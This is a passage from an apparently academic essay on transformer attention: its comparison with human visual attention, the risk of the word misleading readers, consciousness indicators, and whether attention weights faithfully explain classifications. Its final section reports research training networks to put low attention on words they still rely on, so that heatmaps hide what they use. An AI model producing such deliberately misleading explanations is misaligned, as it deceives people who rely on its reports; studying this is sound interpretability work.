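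The conclusion that this is "not attention" also depends on a theory of attention. Mehrani and Tsotsos describe human visual attention as mechanisms that restrict processing to parts of a scene because processing everything would be intractable, and they give feedback an important role. By that standard, a vision transformer falls short of full human attention regardless of how it responds to any image. On Wu's account, the test is whether a subject selected something to guide a response, and a map of odd items can't show whether that happened.

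Their argument about similarity has a gap too. A head compares one patch's query with another patch's key, and training can make these quite different functions of the same vector. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, write the score between patches $x_i$ and $x_j$, before scaling, as

$$x_i^{\top}\,(W_q^{\top}W_k)\,x_j$$

where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. For example, let (1, 0) stand for a patch of dog and (0, 1) for a patch of grass, and let the combined matrix be

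$$W_q^{\top}W_k=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The dog patch then scores 1 with grass and 0 with another patch of dog. This head would draw information from the dog's surroundings rather than group the dog's parts.

Pan and colleagues checked how common this is in 16 models from six families, using the same photographs of odd objects. For one patch on the odd object and one on an ordinary object, they measured how the patch's attention weights were split among objects of the same kind, objects of the other kind and the background. In most models, early layers gave most weight to objects of the same kind, and later layers gave more to objects of the other kind or the background.

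They also broke the combined matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, and measured how closely each pair matched. A cosine of 1 means that patches attend to similar patches, and 0 means that the two directions are unrelated. The average cosine was high in early layers and tended to fall in later ones, reaching 0 in the middle layers of some models. However, SimMIM, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, gave more weight to similar patches again in its last layers, but it stopped doing so after further training on classification.

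Similarity grouping therefore describes many early layers reasonably well but self-attention in general poorly. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) goes further by separating what a patch shows from where it is, since either can cause two patches to interact. None of this makes the mechanism more like human attention. People also use context, such as the grass, to interpret the dog, but psychologists don't usually call this attention.

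### Searching for a target

Researchers can also compare how people and networks behave, without examining the networks' internals. People find a yellow square among blue squares about equally fast however many blue squares there are. Psychologists call this task feature search. In conjunction search, the other items are yellow circles and blue squares, so no single feature identifies the target, and people take longer to find it as items are added.

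Zhang and colleagues tested 1,250 people and three small Google models on the same images, which contained 4 to 256 items each. Conditions that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their error rates across 18 conditions. When colour alone identified the target, the models made errors less than 5% of the time. In the hardest conjunction searches with many items, they were wrong 40–50% of the time, which is close to guessing.

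When the target was absent, people usually took longer and made fewer mistakes. The models tended to give the same answer whether or not the target was there. When searching for a plain square among 256 items, where the others differed only in texture, the models missed about half of the targets but almost never reported one that wasn't there. Zhang and colleagues caution that people and models may share difficulties because of the images themselves, which would limit any observer.

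Those models dated from 2025 and answered without writing out any reasoning. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) tested newer models and used the number of reasoning tokens as a stand-in for reaction time. As items were added, the token count stayed flat in feature search and rose in conjunction search, as reaction time does in people. The strongest models stayed accurate where weaker ones fell to chance. But each extra item added more tokens when the target was present, whereas it adds more to people's reaction time when the target is absent. The models also counted accurately in displays where people would lose count. The resemblance is therefore partial, and because both studies measured answers and effort rather than attention weights, they do not show whether the weights had anything to do with it.

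### Grouping objects and matching gaze

*Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) used transformers to predict how quickly people group the parts of an object. The researchers asked 72 students to keep their eyes on a central dot and judge whether a second dot lay on the same object. People were faster when it did, and fastest when the dots were also close together. The researchers' program started at the central dot and spread step by step to image patches with similar features. They used the number of steps it took to reach the second dot to predict the reaction time.

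Predictions based on the best transformer's features correlated at 0.25 with people's reaction times, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for convolutional networks. The program compared queries with queries, keys with keys or values with values, so it didn't use attention weights. The researchers also added the gradual spreading themselves. They call this spreading "object-based attention", but Mehrani and Tsotsos say this kind of grouping by similarity is not attention.

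*Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2025) compares attention weights with human eye movements. The researchers trained 36 vision transformers on the same photographs, half of the models with labels and half with DINO, a method that uses no labels. In DINO, a network that sees large and small crops of a picture learns to match the output of a second copy that sees only large crops. Vision transformers have an extra token, called the class token, that gathers information from the image patches for the final output. The researchers treated the point to which the class token gave the most weight in an attention head as that head's "gaze", and compared it with where people looked while watching a 77-second video.

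The five best heads of the 12-layer DINO networks were about as close to typical human gaze as the 27 adults with typical development were. Heads from networks trained with labels were much further away. Picking the best five of 72 heads makes a match easier to find, but this alone doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers also picked the best heads from the label-trained networks.

In the layers that matched people best, only 24 of 144 heads focused on faces. Another 92 covered whole figures, and 28 focused mainly on the background. The face heads focused on faces about 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adults. The match was weaker for cartoons and weaker still for nature films. In a six-second clip of two boys talking, adults switched between the boys' faces four times, almost in unison, while the face heads stayed mostly on one boy. The network processed each frame separately,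 so it had no information about movement.

Yamamoto and colleagues also dispute the finding about odd items. Their face heads highlighted the odd region in five artificial images, and they suggest that Mehrani and Tsotsos missed this effect because they used networks trained with labels. That explanation is incomplete, because the BEiT networks in the earlier study had first learned to fill in hidden patches without labels. The two studies also measured different things. Yamamoto and colleagues mapped the class token's weights, while Mehrani and Tsotsos left out the class token and mapped outputs. Yamamoto and colleagues gave no detection rates for the odd items, and five examples aren't enough to show how reliably the effect occurs.

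A more controlled comparison was less favorable to transformers. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four captioning networks that differed only in their image encoder and in the decoder that wrote the caption. They compared the decoders' attention weights with the eye movements of 49 people looking at the same 200 photographs. Networks with an older recurrent decoder, which used the 2014 attention of Bahdanau and colleagues, matched people 81–89% as well as people matched each other. Transformer decoders reached 47–74%, even when scored on whichever of their 32 heads matched people best. These percentages are high partly because people agree so little. The correlation between two people's gaze maps averaged about 0.25 to 0.27, and the networks' correlations with people ranged from 0.12 to 0.24.

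In one experiment, some people described a whole scene, and others said what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The transformer decoders' attention maps changed more between these tasks than people's gaze did, and the recurrent decoders' maps changed less. But the researchers had trained the networks further for the second task, while the people had only received different instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network can redirect its attention on request.

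### Which human effects have appeared in networks?

| Effect in people | Evidence from networks |
|---|---|
| A unique colour makes a target easy to find among any number of items | Yes, in behaviour |
| Conjunction search gets harder as items are added | Yes, in behaviour |
| People search longer when the target is absent | No: some models favour one answer, and others reverse the pattern |
| An odd item stands out | **Disputed**: no in module outputs, yes in five examples of class-token weights |
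| Judging two dots is faster when they lie on one object | Partly, with a spreading procedure that researchers added |
| Viewers of drama look mostly at faces | Yes, in a minority of heads after DINO training |
| Viewers switch between speakers in a conversation | No, when the network processes frames separately |
| Gaze changes with the task | Yes, but after further training instead of a new instruction |

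Even a perfect match with human gaze would not show that a network uses the same mechanism as human attention. Yamamoto and colleagues included three programs trained directly on records of human gaze, two of them convolutional networks. All three matched adults well on drama, cartoons and nature films but didn't respond to the odd regions in the artificial images. A network can therefore predict where people look without a transformer's attention mechanism and without reproducing another basic effect of human attention. Similarly, people look longer at long and rare words when reading, so a head that gave more weight to longer words would partly match their reading times, whatever the rest of the network did with those words.

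A match with human gaze is more informative when the network wasn't trained on gaze data, as with DINO, because it suggests that learning from pictures alone can lead a network to give more weight to some of the regions people look at. It doesn't show that those regions determined the output, which researchers can test only by changing the weights or the picture and checking whether the output changes. A poor match doesn't show that a network selects badly either, since maps that highlight several regions at once can help classification more than maps that imitate human gaze. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of human attention, since students in Adeli and colleagues' study kept their eyes on one dot while they judged another.

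## Does the word attention lead to bad inferences?

Finding out whether a network resembles a person takes experiments on both. It is tempting to skip them and reason from the name of the mechanism:

1. Whatever has attention overlooks some of what is in front of it.
2. Transformers have attention.
3. Therefore transformers overlook some of what is in front of them.

The first premise is plausible if "attention" means what psychologists study, since half the people who counted basketball passes didn't notice the gorilla. The second premise is true if "attention" means the calculation with queries, keys and values. But the argument is valid only if the word means the same thing in both premises, and neither meaning makes both clearly true, a fault philosophers call equivocation. If "attention" means the calculation, the first premise has to hold for kernel smoothing too, and a kernel smoother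 that estimates a house price can use every past sale in its records. If it means what psychologists study, the second premise is the point in dispute, and finding a softmax in the code doesn't establish it.

Even if "attention" had the same meaning throughout, the inference could fail, because psychologists' evidence for the first premise comes from people and other animals, which have much in common besides attention. A transformer that attended in exactly the human sense might still lack a property that people have because of something else, such as eyes that see sharply only at the centre.

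The same switch of meaning can lead someone to deny that a transformer has attention, on the grounds that attention requires a limited capacity and a transformer has no such limit. That argument is valid, but its conclusion is about attention in the psychological sense. It gives no reason to doubt that the network computes attention weights or that those weights affect its output.

An argument that equivocates on the word "attention" can still have a true conclusion. Conjunction searches do get harder for some vision-language models as items are added, much as they do for people. Researchers learned this by testing the models on these searches, and the result would be the same if the attention mechanism had another name.

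### Wishful mnemonics and suggestive definitions

The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about such names in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), where he called program labels like UNDERSTAND and GOAL "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his view that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

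The same test can be applied to an attention head by replacing "attention" with "G0034". "The frisbee got a G0034 weight of 0.3" is as useful to an engineer as the original sentence, but "The network has G0034, so it overlooks things" is not persuasive. Anyone defending that conclusion has to point to something the component does, for example that raising one item's weight lowers the others. That fact is relevant to a comparison with human attention, and it can be stated without the word "attention".

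Mitchell applies McDermott's complaint to "learning". People who have learned something can usually use it in new contexts, but many machine-learning systems could not, and researchers in a subfield called transfer learning worked on the problem. Language models have since become much better at this. But people also used the word "learning" for the systems that failed, so the word was never evidence that a system could use what it had learned in new contexts.

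Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, distinguish several ways such language goes wrong. A suggestive definition introduces a technical term that also has an everyday meaning, "sneaking in connotations without the need to argue for them". Their examples include "curiosity", "fear" and "thought vectors". Once the technical meaning is in use, they argue, every later paper will confuse readers whether it adopts the term or replaces it. Overloading is the loose use of a word that already has a precise technical meaning, as when "deconvolution" came to name an operation that doesn't reverse a convolution.

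"Attention" fits the first description better than the second, because psychologists had not agreed on a precise meaning for researchers to blur. Lipton and Steinhardt also discuss what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which pack many meanings together. Minsky thought the mental processes such words cover might not share "a single cause or origin". Attention is on his own list, and machine learning has given it yet another meaning.

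### The case for keeping the word

Computer engineers have borrowed mental vocabulary for decades. *Machinery of the Mind* gives the example of "memory", their term for chips that temporarily store data. Hardly anyone concludes from the term that a laptop recalls past experiences. Physicists similarly borrowed the word "work". In physics, a person who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it, but nobody infers that their arm won't ache. A borrowed term can acquire its own definition and lose its old associations, at least among people who use it every day.

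This is a good defence of the formula's name, because Vaswani and colleagues' equation defines exactly what an attention head computes, and a reader who keeps to the equation will not go wrong. The defence is weaker for "attends to", which has no single technical definition. Some researchers use the phrase for a large weight, and others for a large gradient in a network with no attention component, so a reader can confuse these meanings without thinking about psychology. The comparison with memory chips is also limited, because a memory chip does nothing else that resembles a mind. A language model holds conversations, which probably makes the psychological reading of "attention" more tempting.

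A second defence is that the analogy gives researchers hypotheses to test. Zhao and colleagues say that the shared term has caused ambiguities, and they call transformer attention essentially a mathematical construct. Yet they also ask which features of human attention, such as its limited capacity, would be worth building into AI, and warn that some may be a hindrance. An engineer can build a network with a similar capacity limit and measure whether it performs better.

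Lipton and Steinhardt accept this use if writers qualify it properly. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, for comparing dropout with sexual reproduction only in a section labelled "Motivation".

### Attention among the indicators of consciousness

The meaning of "attention" matters when researchers assess whether an AI system might be conscious, because some theories of consciousness give attention a central role. Someone relying only on the name could argue that consciousness requires attention and transformers have attention, so transformers meet that requirement.

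In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) avoid this shortcut by stating in computational terms what each theory of consciousness requires. Their working assumption is computational functionalism, the view that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They derive 14 "indicator properties" from several scientific theories and treat a system that has more of them as a better candidate for consciousness. One co-author, Yoshua Bengio, added the term "attention" to the 2014 translation paper.

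Two of the indicators that mention attention come from global workspace theory. On this theory, the mind contains many specialised modules that work in parallel and share information through a limited-capacity workspace, and a mental state is conscious when the workspace broadcasts it to all the modules. The third comes from attention schema theory, on which the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention. On this view, a person consciously sees an apple if the model represents them as attending to it.

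| Indicator | What it requires | What self-attention in a transformer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Limited-capacity workspace | A bottleneck, and a selective attention mechanism that determines what gets through | Weights that favour some items, but no clear bottleneck |
| State-dependent attention | Selection that depends on the system's current state, so that it can consult modules one after another in a complex task | Weights that depend on the current vectors, but no separate workspace that consults modules |
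| Attention schema | A predictive model of the current state of attention, which helps to control it | No built-in model of the weights |

Grace Lindsay wrote the report's explanation of why self-attention may not be enough. She grants that attention in the brain often multiplies the activity of neurons, much as an attention head multiplies value vectors. But neuroscientists often attribute attention in the brain to feedback from later stages, while self-attention processes all its inputs in parallel. In the neural version of global workspace theory, a representation also enters the workspace by "ignition", which either happens or doesn't, whereas softmax produces graded weights. Lindsay concludes that self-attention falls short only to the extent that a theory requires these features.

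Butlin and colleagues then consider the best case for a workspace in a transformer, which is that the residual stream could be the workspace, since it has fewer dimensions than the layers that use it. Information that one head writes there is available to later heads at any position. But they doubt that the stream forms a bottleneck, because it is as wide as the network's input. They also object that information never returns to the head that wrote it, because the stream only runs upwards. If each module belongs to one layer, no information reaches all the modules, and if modules extend across layers, the stream is no longer distinct from them. They call the case for any of the workspace indicators relatively weak.

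Their objection about feedback is weaker for a model that writes text, because its output becomes part of its input. Programs called language agents also combine such a model with stored memories and plans. According to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have a global workspace in the relevant sense. Their argument depends on how the parts of the whole agent exchange information, which can't be inferred from the presence of attention heads.

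The same formula can appear in a system that comes closer to global workspace theory. In one proposed design, the workspace's current state produces a query, each module produces a key, and the resulting weights determine how much each module contributes to the workspace. Butlin and colleagues say this could provide state-dependent attention. They also examine Perceiver, a network that uses attention to pass large inputs into a smaller internal space. Perceiver arguably has modules, a bottleneck and selection that depends on its state, but it lacks global broadcast. Perceiver and a standard transformer both use queries and keys, but their assessments differ because the rest of each network is arranged differently.

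In 2023 Butlin and colleagues concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators of consciousness. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* reports that researchers have since built a system intended to have all the workspace indicators. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin, Long and their colleagues propose using indicators to adjust the probability that a particular system is conscious. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains, the 2025 paper also argues that the method can accommodate theories that reject computational functionalism.

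One such rival is biological naturalism, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes as the claim that consciousness requires a living substrate. If that is right, a conventional computer could have every form of attention in the table and still not be conscious. The link between attention and consciousness is also disputed in people, since Wu thinks the blindsight patient GY attended to a disc he never consciously saw.

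### Networks with a model of their own attention

Researchers have added attention schemas to networks, mainly to see whether a model of attention helps a network control its attention. In 2021 Wilterson and Graziano trained a small network to catch a ball that fell along an unpredictable path. The network received a noisy picture of the scene and could move a "spotlight", a patch without noise. One version also received an attention schema, a second input that showed where the spotlight was. Butlin and colleagues report that the network learned the task much better with the schema than without it.

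*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) counts this as support for the theory's claim that a model of attention improves control. The support is limited by what "attention" and "model" mean in the experiment. Butlin and colleagues point out that the spotlight was a movable feature of the input, not a process inside the network. The researchers also supplied the schema as an accurate signal, so the network didn't have to learn or predict anything about its attention. Without that signal, the network would have had to infer the spotlight's position from where the noise was missing, and almost any controller does better when it is given the position of the thing it controls.

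Dianbo Liu and colleagues came closer to meeting the indicator in 2023. Their agents had ordinary attention layers and a recurrent network that learned to predict what those layers would do and also influenced them. On simple tasks involving several agents in two-dimensional worlds, this arrangement did better than other arrangements of the same components. Their schema is a learned, predictive model, but it models a set of attention weights.

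*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explicitly distinguishes the two meanings. Its networks sorted pictures into categories, and those with an attention schema were trained with 95% of the weight on sorting and 5% on predicting their own attention. The paper acknowledges that people may not need much attention to sort pictures, but the task was suitable because the networks relied on transformer attention to do it.

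Whether such a network has the schema indicator therefore depends on what the schema must model. When Butlin and colleagues discuss how schemas are useful for AI, they take attention to be "active control of information flow". Attention weights do control how much of each value vector passes through a head, so it is reasonable to say that the agents of 2023 have the indicator. Someone who thinks the theory is about the kind of attention found in brains can accept every result and still deny that they have it.

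### Does the word mislead anyone?

Critics of mental vocabulary offer little evidence about how it affects readers. Mitchell argues that calling such terms shorthand doesn't excuse them, because shorthand can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think. She supports this with published statements, such as an IBM executive's claim that the company's Watson program could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and a headline that computers were getting better than humans at reading. These examples show how people write about AI, but not what readers concluded or whether different words would have changed their conclusions.

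Later papers on attention have also dropped qualifications that earlier writers used, such as the quotation marks around "sees" and the word "implicit" in descriptions of Mamba's attention. Experts may have been misled, but the writers may also have dropped the qualifications to save space.

People do attribute minds to machines too readily. Butlin and colleagues cite research that links this to a system's appearance, behaviour and apparent autonomy, and to the user's need for company. They illustrate the effect of convincing conversation with the case of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Such conversation could have the same effect on someone who had never heard of an attention head.

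An experiment could test how the word "attention" affects readers' inferences. Two randomly assigned groups would read the same description of a transformer, except that one version would say "attention weight" and the other "mixing weight". Both groups would then answer questions about whether the model noticed a certain word, ignored the rest of the sentence or was aware of anything. With enough readers, a consistent difference between the groups' answers would be due to the name.

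## Do attention weights show which words decided a classification?

A heatmap over a film review can persuade people that a classifier judged the review by the highlighted words, whether or not it did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the model's output. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

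Jacovi and Goldberg argue that we can't test whether an explanation is faithful by measuring whether it helps people do their work. They describe an imaginary program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would do better with the highlights because they would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking words, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers. Asking people whether an explanation is faithful doesn't work either, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model well enough not to need the explanation.

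To find out which words decided a classification, researchers change something in the model or its input and record what happens to the output. Three 2019 studies tested attention weights this way, mostly in recurrent classifiers much simpler than a transformer. In a typical classifier of this kind, a BiLSTM (a pair of LSTMs, one reading forwards and the other backwards) produces a vector for each word. A single attention component weights these vectors and adds them up, and a last layer turns the sum into a probability for each class. Each word has just one attention weight, so researchers don't have to choose which layer or head to examine.

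### "Waste" or "was"

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, give the example of a film reviewer who considered leaving after 15 minutes and later wrote "what a waste of time". Their classifier put the probability that the review was positive at 0.01, and the heatmap of its attention weights makes "waste" look responsible. They then replaced the weights with a different set that highlights "was", leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and the output was still 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be mainly responsible for the output, so presenting the heatmap as the explanation is misleading. Even randomly shuffling the weights among the words changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

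They ran similar tests on ten datasets, with tasks such as sorting news by topic, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about a text. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and again by gradient, and compared the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of word pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. A tau of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. They also compared the attention ranking with a leave-one-out ranking, which orders words by how much the output changes when each one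 is removed.

The averages for gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with a BiLSTM, and from 0.48 to 0.84 with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. The table shows some of the tasks, with a number for each class in two-class tasks.

| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, words processed separately | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
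| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The gradient test compares explicit attention with implicit attention, because gradients are the entries of the Jacobian, which Graves uses to show implicit attention. A low tau shows that the words with the largest weights are often not the ones the output is most sensitive to. It doesn't show which ranking, if either, is closer to what decided the classification. Jain and Wallace say they do not treat gradients as the ground truth.

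The gap between the two encoders also has a partly mathematical cause. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients. If the vector $h_t$ depends only on the word $x_t$, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_t}\sum_{s}\alpha_s h_s=\alpha_t\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The attention weight $\alpha_t$ is a factor in the word's gradient, so doubling the weight doubles the gradient. For that reason alone, the rankings of words by weight and by gradient are likely to agree. In a BiLSTM, however, every word can affect every vector, so a word's gradient adds up contributions from all positions, and the weight at its own position is only one of many that affect it.

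Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and took the median change in the output. The change was small for many texts, including some in which a single word had most of the weight. But when the classifier had found signs of diabetes, shuffling changed its prediction a great deal, perhaps because the prediction depended on a few words in the notes that are near-certain indicators of the disease.

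Finally, they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question-answering tasks). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts the search got close to that maximum, though the Diabetes dataset was again an exception.

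### Erasing sentences until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention weights to a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention component, regardless of which words the information in those vectors came from. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 again, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink, giving the last layer a kind of input it had not received in training.

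Their classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. In one design, the last attention component assigns weights to whole sentences instead of words. Erasing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision for only about 9% to 14% of texts. The weights carried some information, because erasing the top sentence changed the decision more often than erasing a random one. But for 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the decision, although this component usually had ten sentences or fewer to weight. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences in a text often point to the same class, so the classifier can reach the same decision without any one of them.

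They then erased one item after another, starting with the largest weight, until the decision changed. A ranking that puts the decisive items first should need few erasures. Suppose that a classifier calls a text positive when the weighted average of its sentences' scores is above 0, and that the text has three sentences:

| Sentence | Attention weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 |
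| C | 0.2 | −4 |

The average is 0.9. Erasing A, which has the largest weight, leaves B and C with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and an average of 0.8, so the classification is still positive. It becomes negative only if B is erased too. Erasing B alone is enough to make it negative, because A and C average −0.43. A ranking by gradient, which here means how fast the output rises with a sentence's weight, would put B first.

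The real classifiers gave similar results. In every one with an encoder, erasing words by gradient ranking changed the decision sooner on at least 1.6 times as many texts as erasing them by attention ranking did. Where attention covered hundreds of words, the researchers often had to erase a large share of them to change the decision, whichever ranking they used. But in classifiers without an encoder, decisions changed after far fewer erasures, and attention weights did about as well as gradients or better.

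The test favours gradients in one respect, because it lowers attention weights, and the derivative of the decision with respect to a weight estimates the effect of lowering it. But people who read a heatmap as showing what the decision depended on are making a claim about that same effect. Serrano and Smith also don't need the gradient ranking to be correct, since they use it only to show that a smaller set of decisive items existed and that the attention ranking missed it. They conclude that attention weights are a noisy predictor of importance, which fits their results better than a simple yes or no.

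### Weights that the network would not produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They object that an attention distribution "is not a primitive", because the weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace swapped in weights from outside and chose a new set for each text. Nobody had shown that any trained network would highlight "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention weights can be an explanation without being the only one. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces their weighted vectors to a single number, so many different sets of weights can give the same result.

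The point about 179 tokens is a good reply to the adversarial search. With countless sets of weights to choose from, a search will often find one that keeps the output at 0.01, which does not show that the weights are unimportant. The point is a weaker reply to the shuffling, because a random shuffle does nothing to preserve the output. If the output hardly changes in most of 100 shuffles, then which word had which weight can't have mattered much for that text. The network would never have produced the shuffled weights, but that makes little difference, because changing the weights can still show whether they affect the output.

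Several explanations of one prediction can all be acceptable if they only need to be plausible. But when the aim is a faithful account of how the words led to the output, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that very different attention weights that produce the same prediction are a reason for concern.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest is to train the classifier with equal weights on all words. If it does as well as the classifier with learned attention weights, they argued, there is no point in using the learned weights as an explanation. They scored the classifiers by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right. With equal weights, F1 on IMDb fell from 0.902 to 0.879. On two news tasks it fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those tasks. One of them was the baseball and hockey task, where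 Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks from different random starting parameters and compared their attention weights. The weights varied a good deal for hospital notes of patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those notes less remarkable. They varied surprisingly little for SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews.

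They also trained complete networks as adversaries, so that the misleading weights came from the network's own attention component. Training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where the first term is the difference between the new network's predictions and the original's, the second is the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. On all four remaining tasks, this produced networks with clearly different weights and about the same F1 as the original. The differences were smaller than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. For one IMDb review, the search had moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

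Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using such an adversary to disprove faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They leave open whether this is true, but it seems too strong. Two networks, like two sorting programs, can reach the same result by different steps. In that case, each network's attention weights could be faithful to its own reasoning. The adversary does show that the predictions alone don't determine the weights.

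### A simpler network as judge

In their remaining test, which they call a diagnostic, Wiegreffe and Pinter pass attention weights to a different, simple network. This network processes each word separately, without context, and must use the supplied weights to combine the words. If the weights pick out informative words, the network should classify well.

| Network | Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | IMDb | SST |
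|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Its own | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| BiLSTM | Equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Simple | Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple | Its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Simple | From the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Simple | From a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple network more than its own learned weights did, and on three of the tasks the adversary's weights were far worse than the BiLSTM's. On the Anemia task (telling chronic from acute anemia), the adversary's weights did as well as the BiLSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset's many positive cases and to a few strongly indicative words that kept the two sets of weights closer together. The drop from 0.753 to 0.503 on Diabetes is harder to interpret, because the adversary with that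 setting of $\lambda$ was a weaker classifier, with an F1 of 0.690. The comparison is cleaner on IMDb, where the adversary scored 0.905 but its weights brought the simple network only to 0.700.

This is good evidence that ordinary training puts weight on informative words. It is much weaker evidence that the weights are faithful, meaning that they show which words the BiLSTM relied on. If doctors highlighted the important words in each hospital note, their highlights would probably guide the simple network well too, but they would contain no information about the BiLSTM. Conversely, the IMDb adversary's weights are a poor guide for a network that reads words one at a time, but the adversary reads words in context and classifies very well with them. The diagnostic therefore measures how useful the weights are to another model, which is close to the kind of test that Jacovi and Goldberg warn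 against.

### Importance methods that disagree with one another

Jain and Wallace's correlation test assumes that good measures of importance agree. Neely, Schouten and colleagues tested this assumption in *Order in the Court* (2021). They compared five established methods on five tasks, using a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer. The methods included LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for many altered copies of a text, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline.

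| Average Kendall's tau | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Between the other methods | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Between attention and the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

For the transformer, the methods agreed with attention weights combined across its layers slightly more than they agreed with one another. If low agreement disqualified attention as an explanation, it would also disqualify nearly all the methods researchers used to judge it. Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement does not measure quality. Several rankings may each capture a different part of what a model does, and for many words there may be no right order. For example, if two words together create a contradiction, it is hard to say which is more important.

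If two methods are both meant to rank words by the effect of deleting them and their rankings conflict, at least one must be wrong. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while LIME describes the effect of removing words, so a low tau between them may only mean that they are not interchangeable. Jain and Wallace's result supports the more modest claim that attention weights in a BiLSTM measure something different from the usual importance methods, and that those methods have more in common with one another than with attention.

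### Training a network to hide what it uses

A developer may want a classifier's attention weights to mislead. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to put little weight on certain "impermissible" words while continuing to use them. They added a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

$$-\lambda\log(1-m)$$

Here $m$ is the total attention weight on the impermissible words. The penalty is 0.69$\lambda$ if they get half the weight and 4.6$\lambda$ if they get 99% of it.

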